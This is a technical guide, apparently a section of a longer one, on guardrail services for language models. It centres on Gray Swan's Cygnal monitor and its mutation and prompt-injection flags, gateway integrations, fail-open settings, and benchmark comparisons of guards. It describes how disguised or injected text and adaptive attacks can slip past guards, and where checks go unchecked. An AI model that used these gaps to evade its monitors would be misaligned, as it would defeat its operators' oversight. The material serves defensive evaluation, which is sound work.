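`ipi` stands for indirect prompt injection. A tool is an outside program or source, such as a web search, that the target model can use. Suppose the library's chatbot looks up reviews of a novel, and one page contains a hidden instruction to recommend a particular publisher. Cygnal can flag the instruction only if the application sends it the page, marked as a tool result.

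The operator can set each rule to Block or Observe. If a text breaks only Observe rules, `violation` is 0 and the original score appears in `observe_violation`, so the request passes but leaves a record. If the text also breaks a Block rule, the ordinary score applies. The library could set a new rule to Observe for a month and review the recorded violations before switching it to Block.

Gray Swan's *Moderation Requests* describes an earlier version of the service, which returned the two yes-or-no flags in different modes. The mode for ordinary content returned the mutation flag and the text's language, and the mode for AI agents returned the prompt injection flag. Gray Swan's *Monitor Requests* describes a later version that returns both flags.

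### Three requests to the library

Suppose the only rule in the library's policy is to flag requests to reveal how a detective novel ends. Three readers write to the chatbot.

1. The first asks, in ordinary spelling, who the culprit is in this month's novel.
2. The second asks about opening hours but has copied the question from a scanned leaflet, which put a space between all the letters.
3. The third asks who the culprit is, with the same spacing.

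The scores and flags in the table are invented. Gray Swan doesn't say whether spaced letters would set the real mutation flag.

| | Culprit, plain | Opening hours, spaced | Culprit, spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| `violation` | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| `violated_rules` | 1 | None | 1 |
| `mutation` | False | True | True |
| Result at a threshold of 0.5 | Block | Pass | Block |
| Further action | Tell the reader about the rule | Remove the spaces and answer | Save the request for a moderator |

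The first reader may not know the rule, so an explanation is more useful than a warning. The second has done nothing wrong and should get an answer. The third may be trying to get around the rule, or may have copied the question from a badly scanned page. One such request is weak evidence of bad intent, but a moderator might look into an account that sends many.

An operator who blocked every request with either signal would refuse the question about opening hours, and could refuse many other harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests break a rule, and 50 of those are disguised. Suppose the mutation flag is true for all 50 disguised requests and for 2% of harmless ones, such as those containing code. Blocking on the flag alone would stop 50 forbidden requests and refuse 1,998 harmless ones, a precision of about 2.4%.

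The flag is better suited to choosing which requests need a second check. If the spacing had lowered the third request's score to 0.35, the request would have passed. The application could respond to the flag by normalising the text (here, removing the extra spaces) and sending the clean copy to Cygnal, which might then score it at 0.93, like the first request. With the numbers above, this would increase the number of checks by 2,048, or about 2%. Gray Swan doesn't describe this procedure or report how much a disguise lowers the violation score, which the procedure's value would depend on.

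### Whether the mutation flag blocks anything

Gray Swan's sample code blocks a text only if the violation score is at least 0.5 or the check fails. Four other products that connect to Cygnal also base their documented decisions on the violation score, and none is documented as blocking a request because of the mutation flag alone. Gray Swan omits the flag from its list of the fields that determine an application's decision.

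Three of the four products are gateways, which pass an application's requests to many models. TrueFoundry, LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and Bifrost's *Gray Swan Cygnal* all describe comparing the violation score with a threshold. The fourth product, OpenHands, is software for AI agents. It converts the score into a low, medium or high risk level and can use that to decide whether an agent's action needs the user's approval.

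Dutta Gupta (2026), in *Gray Swan integration with TrueFoundry*, presents the mutation flag as part of the gateway's protection against disguised attacks. He also says the gateway decides by checking the violation field. A request with a true mutation flag and a low violation score would therefore pass.

An operator can still block prompts for being disguised, either by writing code that acts on the flag or by adding a rule against encoded text. Under such a rule, an encoded request counts as a violation and should get a high score. Detecting a mutation may also raise the violation score inside Cygnal, but Gray Swan doesn't say.

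### Where the checks go

An application can use Cygnal to check inputs, outputs or both, and Gray Swan recommends checking both. If the model uses tools, the application can also check each tool call before it runs and each result that comes back.

The application's own instructions belong in a separate system message. Cygnal treats everything in a user message as the user's words, so adding instructions there can affect detection.

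An input check needn't delay the answer, because an application can start the check and the target model at the same time. If Cygnal then finds a violation, the TrueFoundry gateway cancels the model's work if the answer isn't ready yet. The LiteLLM gateway's parallel mode withholds the answer but lets the model finish, so the operator pays for text that nobody receives. LiteLLM recommends this mode only for recording violations.

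Cygnal may not check every answer, even when it is connected to a gateway. Many applications stream answers, sending them to the user piece by piece as the model writes. The Bifrost gateway doesn't send streamed answers to Cygnal if they contain only text. If a streamed answer includes a tool call, Bifrost holds back the rest until Cygnal has checked the whole answer, but the user may already have received the text before the call.

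### Reasoning modes and the threshold

Cygnal has three reasoning modes. Reasoning is off by default, and Cygnal gives a verdict directly. In hybrid mode it reasons when needed, and in thinking mode it always goes through guided reasoning before giving a verdict. Gray Swan says reasoning can improve detection but gives no measurements. It recommends leaving reasoning off for most live traffic and using thinking mode for work such as security reviews, where speed matters less. LiteLLM's recommended settings use hybrid mode.

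According to Gray Swan's guide, Cygnal doesn't return its reasoning, although the sample reply in the company's technical reference, *Cygnal Monitor*, contains a field for it. If the guide is right, a moderator can see which rules Cygnal marked as broken but can't compare its reasoning with its verdict, which gpt-oss-safeguard lets its operators do.

All three gateways use a default threshold of 0.5, and LiteLLM and TrueFoundry count a score of exactly 0.5 as a violation. This default may not be the best setting for a particular application, and Gray Swan tells developers in its sample code to adjust it. LiteLLM and Bifrost users can change the threshold in their settings, but TrueFoundry customers have to contact the company.

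Gray Swan (2026) suggests that TrueFoundry customers start by recording violations without blocking anything, then use the scores on real traffic to choose a threshold. The scores show how many requests each threshold would block. To estimate the error rates, someone also has to label a sample of the traffic, including some requests with low scores.

### When the guard fails to answer

A guard that runs on a remote service can time out, return an error or send an unusable reply. The operator has to decide in advance whether the guard should then fail open, which lets the unchecked text through, or fail closed, which blocks it.

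If a Cygnal check fails, LiteLLM by default logs the failure and lets the request proceed. It waits up to 30 seconds for a reply, so a user could wait that long without the request being checked. Operators can make the request fail instead by setting `fail_open` to false. Gray Swan's sample code waits up to 10 seconds and blocks the request if the check fails. TrueFoundry's "Enforce" setting also blocks requests when a check fails, and another setting lets them through.

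LiteLLM treats a reply as a failed check if the score is missing or isn't a number from 0 to 1. It also ignores the score in any reply that reports an error. Cygnal can report an error in a reply whose status code indicates success, so an application that checked only the status code and treated a missing score as 0 would pass the text as harmless.

When failures are rare and random, the choice has little effect on average error rates. Suppose a guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one check in 1,000 fails. Failing open lowers recall to

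0.999 × 90% ≈ 89.9%,

while failing closed raises the share of harmless requests refused to about 1.1%. Outages are different because the failures come together. For as long as an outage lasts, a guard that fails open catches nothing, and one that fails closed stops the service.

Gray Swan advises failing closed when an unchecked answer or tool call carries real risk, and failing open when keeping the service running matters more. The library could reasonably fail open for questions about opening hours. If its chatbot could also cancel a reader's membership, the check on that action should fail closed.

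Leaving out the policy ID could make every check fail. LiteLLM describes the ID as optional and says that Cygnal uses a content safety policy without one. TrueFoundry says much the same. But Gray Swan's current guide and Bifrost's documentation both say that there is no default policy and that a request without an ID returns an error. Default policies did exist in the version that *Monitor Requests* describes, so LiteLLM's and TrueFoundry's instructions may be out of date. If the current guide is right and LiteLLM sends no ID, every request would pass unchecked under LiteLLM's default settings, and the only sign would be the failures in its log.

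### What Gray Swan discloses about accuracy

Gray Swan defines the mutation flag as whether Cygnal detected text formatting or mutation, the same definition it used in its earlier guides. It doesn't explain how Cygnal computes the flag, so the method may resemble the perplexity and normalisation checks described earlier or be a trained classifier. Because the flag is only true or false, an operator can't adjust its sensitivity.

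The definition also leaves the flag's scope unclear. Dutta Gupta says it catches character substitution and encoding, and Bifrost's documentation describes it as detecting attempts to alter content. Both descriptions imply deliberate disguise, but "text formatting" could also cover a table or a block of code. If it does, many harmless requests to a programming assistant would set the flag.

Gray Swan advertises Cygnal as having the "highest block rate, lowest false positive rate, and lowest latency on the market". On its product page, *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, the company also claims the industry's lowest bypass rate and says it trains Cygnal on current attacks from more than 23,000 people. The page gives no error rates to support these claims. Training on recent attacks could reduce the kind of decline that Piet and colleagues measured in a frozen classifier.

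Gray Swan says a typical input check takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and Dutta Gupta gives 100 to 300 milliseconds with reasoning off or in hybrid mode. Both figures come from vendors, and neither source explains how the times were measured.

There seems to be no published independent test of Cygnal's violation score or mutation flag. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026) reports TrueFoundry's own comparison of guards available through its gateway, but the results don't include Cygnal. The comparison's prompt injection test contains 200 attacks, 22 of them encoded, and 200 harmless technical questions. This test would reveal little about how often the mutation flag is wrong even if Cygnal were included, because it has no separate group of harmless but oddly formatted requests.

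An operator can measure how often Cygnal flags disguise in its own traffic. If Cygnal flags none of 300 randomly chosen harmless requests, the true rate for such requests is probably below 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ 300. The operator could then alter copies of the same requests and count how many Cygnal flags. It could also send a rule-breaking request in both plain and altered form to see whether the alteration changes the violation score, which determines whether the gateways block the request.

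## Accuracy, delay and cost in direct comparisons

An operator choosing between designs needs tests that run several guards on the same texts. Wang and colleagues propose judging guards on how well they protect, how much delay and memory they add, and how well harmless requests still work. Most published comparisons cover only some of these criteria, and some of their main scores can rank a useless guard above a useful one.

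### Rules from particular fields and laws

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from more than 150 published policies, including the EU AI Act, guidance from bar associations and the conduct codes of large companies. Language models extracted over 1,000 rules and wrote texts that break them. A model then turned each text into a harmless one with as few edits as possible. In the library's case, a request for the culprit's name might become a request for advice on avoiding spoilers. A guard that responds only to the topic will treat both texts alike.

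The researchers ran 19 guards on the examples, half of which are harmless. The table gives F1 and recall for some of them.

| Guard | Finance | EU AI Act | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text moderation service | 0.000 / 0% | 0.000 / 0% | 0.000 / 0% | 0.008 / 0.4% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.000 / 0% | 0.025 / 1% | 0.003 / 0.1% | 0.033 / 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.585 / 61% | 0.053 / 4% | 0.390 / 29% | 0.835 / 76% |
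| WildGuard | 0.865 / 77% | 0.566 / 73% | 0.550 / 50% | 0.802 / 86% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 0.904 / 86% | 0.679 / 79% | 0.638 / 55% | 0.850 / 90% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 0.859 / 76% | 0.508 / 58% | 0.490 / 33% | 0.839 / 90% |

Kang and colleagues name the false positive rate as a third measure, but their main table leaves it out. Because half of the examples are harmless, the other two figures give an estimate:

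false positive rate = 2 × recall ÷ F1 − 1 − recall

The estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over several sets of examples. For Granite Guardian (3B), the estimate is about 4% on finance and 48% on social media messages, where the model's F1 was 0.711.

A guard that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.667 on this test. No guard beat that on code, and the best score on the EU AI Act was only 0.679. The larger Granite Guardian model had an F1 of 0.640 on code, but most operators would still prefer it to a guard that flags everything, because it caught 51% of the violations and flagged roughly 8% of the harmless texts.

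The same estimate casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' conclusion that larger guards aren't always better. They concluded this partly because the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion-parameter version (0.485 compared with 0.423). But across the fields, the smaller model caught only 44% to 53% of the violations and, by this estimate, flagged a similar share of the harmless texts, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

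### When a rule is outside a classifier's categories

On Instagram's rules, OpenAI's text moderation service had an F1 of 0.426 for harassment of protected groups and 0 for fraud, probably because it has categories for hate and harassment but none for fraud. The 0 may therefore not reflect how well the service applies the categories it has.

Such a score shows that the classifier, as supplied, won't enforce the rule, but not how well it would do after retraining. It also doesn't show how well a guard that accepts instructions would apply the rule if it received it. Kang and colleagues kept every guard's default configuration, so GPT-4o apparently judged the EU AI Act examples without the Act's rules in its input. Poly-Guard therefore tests how much of each field the default settings cover, and provides little evidence about policy-reading guards used as intended.

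Developers can extend a classifier's coverage in later versions. Across 23 categories of Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech, which earlier versions already covered, fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, so an operator who upgrades for a new category should retest the old ones.

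### Whether an agent broke a policy

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, do give the guard the policy it must enforce. Their test, PolicyGuardBench, first appeared in October 2025 and covers AI agents that operate websites. Each example pairs a policy with a log of an agent's clicks and entries, and the guard decides whether the agent broke the policy. For example, an agent told to buy at most one cake breaks the policy by adding a second, even though adding one is allowed.

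The test has about 60,000 pairs, 42.4% of which contain a violation. Wen and colleagues used part of the data to train a small guard, PolicyGuard-4B, which is unrelated to the PolicyGuard test of gpt-oss-safeguard. They measured delay on H100 graphics processors, except for models they accessed remotely, such as Claude. The first row is a calculated baseline.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | F1 | Milliseconds per example |
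|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every example | Baseline | 42.4% | 0.595 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | Fixed classifier | 57.5% | 0.002 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed classifier | 42.5% | 0.595 | 165 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed classifier | 42.4% | 0.595 | 175 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Fixed classifier | 54.6% | 0.347 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Small general model | 69.0% | 0.535 | 26 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Small trained guard | 90.1% | 0.876 | 23 |
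| Gemma-3-12B | General model | 89.6% | 0.877 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Large general model | 90.5% | 0.888 | 305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Large general model | 89.8% | 0.868 | 1,238 |
| Qwen3-235B | Large general model | 88.7% | 0.869 | 3,640 |

Llama Guard 3 and 4 score almost the same as the baseline, so they must have flagged nearly every log. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost none. Elsewhere in the paper, Wen and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labelled clear violations as safe, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

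Training made a small model about as accurate as models many times its size. But Gemma-3-12B came within half a percentage point of PolicyGuard-4B without special training, and took 51 milliseconds, 28 more than PolicyGuard-4B. An operator whose rules change might reasonably accept that delay to avoid training a guard. Li and colleagues also ran policy-reading guards on this test. DynaGuard-4B had an F1 of 0.770 and LPG 0.779, both well above the baseline but below the best general models.

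The order of the leading models means little, because when people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels, most of which came from gpt-oss-120b. A guard trained on such labels may also learn the labelling model's mistakes and score higher for repeating them.

Wen and colleagues examined 1,091 errors that PolicyGuard-4B made on 12,000 test examples and found that 90.3% were missed violations. If violations made up the same 42.4% of the test, the model missed about 19% of them and flagged about 1.5% of the compliant logs. At those rates, its precision would be about 35% if 1% of logs contained violations.

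To combine accuracy and speed, Wen and colleagues divide F1 by the delay in seconds. PolicyGuard-4B scores 38.9 and Llama-3.3-70B scores 2.9. Llama Guard 3 flags everything, but it is fast enough that it would score 3.6, ahead of the most accurate model in the table. A delay limit is more useful to an operator, who can rule out guards that are too slow and compare the error rates of the rest.

The researchers also placed PolicyGuard-4B in front of a working agent to block forbidden actions and make the agent try again. It stopped 72% of them, and the share of tasks that the agent completed within policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. Those percentages match 5 and 8 successes in 49 tasks, so the sample may have been very small. The checks added little delay, since ten of them took about 0.27 seconds in total, while the agent needed 2.86 seconds for each action.

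### What written reasoning adds

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed classifiers with policy-reading guards on five ordinary safety tests and on policies kept out of training. Its guard is unrelated to the one of the same name from Feng and colleagues. The table gives F1, average delay on four A100 graphics processors, and the guard's average output length.

| Guard | Safety tests | New policies | Delay | Output tokens |
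|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.8 s | 3 |
| WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.775 | 1.4 s | 21 |
| DynaGuard-8B, quick verdict | 0.840 | 0.796 | 2.3 s | 58 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.794 | 6.7 s | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 0.912 | 0.867 | 8.1 s | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 0.906 | 0.866 | 22.1 s | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 0.828 | 0.777 | 63.0 s | 1,600 |
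| Gemma-4-26B, a general model | 0.906 | 0.888 | 3.9 s | 121 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 0.908 | 0.882 | 7.5 s | 669 |

Although WildGuard's categories are fixed, it scored only about nine points below gpt-oss-safeguard's best setting on new policies. These policies began as harm categories in public safety datasets, so a classifier trained on ordinary harms can often classify correctly without following the policy. It loses this advantage on PolicyGuardBench, where the rules have little to do with harm.

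More reasoning did not help gpt-oss-safeguard. The medium setting almost tripled the delay for no gain, and the high setting lowered F1 by about nine points. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't explain the drop, but some long answers may have reached a length limit before the model gave a verdict.

AdaGuard predicts which policies in a request are difficult and writes out reasoning only for those. Near the end of its training, reasoning changed about 23% of the verdicts on those policies from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 6 percentage points.

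Keeping the reasoning inside the model, as LPG does, saves more time. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a delay of 57 milliseconds for a guard of this type with eight billion parameters, compared with 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner at the same size. The guard's F1 on harmful requests was also slightly higher, at 0.828 compared with 0.810.

### The cost of one million checks

Suppose an operator checks one million prompts of 200 tokens each. Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model receives and the tokens it writes, so the cost is

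number of prompts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- A fixed classifier receives only the prompt and writes three tokens, the average for Llama Guard 3 in the AdaGuard comparison.
- A policy-reading guard receives the prompt and a 500-token policy. Its output is as long as gpt-oss-safeguard's in that comparison.
- A guard like JailGuard sends the target model eight variants of 200 tokens, and each answer has 300 tokens. The total of 4,000 tokens is at the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues measured.
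- A guard model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. The target model costs ten times as much.

These prices are round figures for illustration, not any provider's current rates, which an operator can put into the formula instead.

| Method | Input tokens per prompt | Output tokens per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier pass | 200 | 3 | $21 |
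| Policy with low reasoning | 700 | 199 | $150 |
| Policy with medium reasoning | 700 | 570 | $298 |
| Policy with high reasoning | 700 | 1,600 | $710 |
| Eight extra answers | 1,600 | 2,400 | $11,200 |

The eight answers cost about 75 times as much as a policy check with low reasoning. Most of that difference comes from assuming a more expensive target model. At the guard's prices, the answers would cost $1,120, still more than seven times as much as the check. The choice of model also matters for policy-reading guards, since *SafePyramid* found that models with similar scores differed greatly in cost.

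The reasoning lengths may be too high for this example, because Kazemi Rad and colleagues usually supplied several policies at once. Some providers also charge less for text repeated across requests, which would make the 500-token policy cheaper.

An operator with its own hardware pays for computing time instead of tokens. At 22.5 milliseconds per check, PolicyGuard-4B would take 6.25 hours to make a million checks on the H100 setup, though its examples differ in length from these prompts.

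Reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the checks. If nearly all prompts are harmless and a person reviews each flagged one for $0.50, every percentage point of false positives adds about $5,000 per million prompts. A policy-reading guard with low reasoning costs $129 more than the classifier for the same volume, so it would make up the difference if its false positive rate were about 0.03 percentage points lower.

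### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

The same guard can score very differently in two papers, even on tests with the same name. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.680 in Li and colleagues' test and 0.842 in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test. ShieldGemma-9B tied with Llama Guard 3 in the first test and scored 0.40 lower in the second. Li and colleagues wrote their own policy lists for HarmBench, which may explain some of the difference.

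Most of the papers calculate F1 for violations alone, while Kazemi Rad and colleagues average it with the F1 for compliant texts. If half of the texts were violations, a guard that flagged everything would score 0.667 by the first method and 0.333 by the second.

Harmless texts make up half of Poly-Guard and 60% of JailGuard's test, and this share also affects F1. The harmless texts differ in difficulty too, because Poly-Guard's are close copies of violations, while JailGuard's came from ordinary collections of instructions.

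Thresholds also differ between papers. Anthropic set its classifiers' thresholds to keep extra refusals below a limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used each guard's default settings. A guard may therefore have higher recall in one paper only because its threshold allowed more false alarms. Results for guards that examine the target model's answers, such as JailGuard, also depend on the choice of target model.

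Delay is also hard to compare, because it depends on hardware, software, text length and how many texts are processed at once. GuardReasoner-8B took about 4 seconds per check in the test by Li and colleagues and 0.79 seconds in *RealGuard*. The median check with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 0.67 seconds in the test by Park and colleagues, but the average was at least 8.1 seconds in the AdaGuard comparison. Even within PolicyGuardBench, Qwen3-235B needed less than a third of the calculations that Llama-3.3-70B did but took twelve times as long.

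An operator can avoid most of these problems by testing every guard on the same attacks, the same sample of its own harmless traffic, and the same hardware. Setting each guard's threshold to give the same false positive rate makes the recall figures comparable. A guard that outputs only a label has no threshold to set, so the operator has to compare both of its error rates with those of the others.

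A guard with high recall on a fixed set of attacks can also lose it when attackers adapt. Kang and colleagues tested five leading guards with attacks aimed at guards, and between 20% and 93% of previously flagged examples got through.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What a new rule requires | Effect of an unseen disguise | Extra model calls per prompt | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
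| Fixed classifier | Usually new examples, retraining and a new threshold | Recall often falls until retraining | One small call, or almost none with a probe | A score and sometimes a category |
| Perplexity filter | It can't enforce rules about content | The filter catches it only if the text looks improbable | One call to a scoring model | The improbable stretch of text |
| Normalisation before another check | A change to the other check | No help if the method doesn't recognise the alteration | None | The text before and after |
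| Active monitoring | A target model that refuses the request and a classifier that recognises the harm | Detection if the template works for other requests | Eleven, plus moderation checks, if the first answer looks harmful | The template and the answers it produced |
| JailGuard | A target model that refuses the request | Detection if small changes break the attack | Eight answers from the target model | The variants and the answers |
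| Policy-reading guard with written reasoning | An edited policy and a new test | Depends on whether the model still understands the text | One long call | The label and the reasoning, which may not be the real basis for it |
| Policy-reading guard without written reasoning | An edited policy and a new test | Depends on whether the model still understands the text | One short call | The verdict and, with LPG, the numbers of the broken rules |
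| Cygnal | An edited policy and a new test | No published measurement | One call to a remote service | A violation score, the broken rules and a mutation flag |
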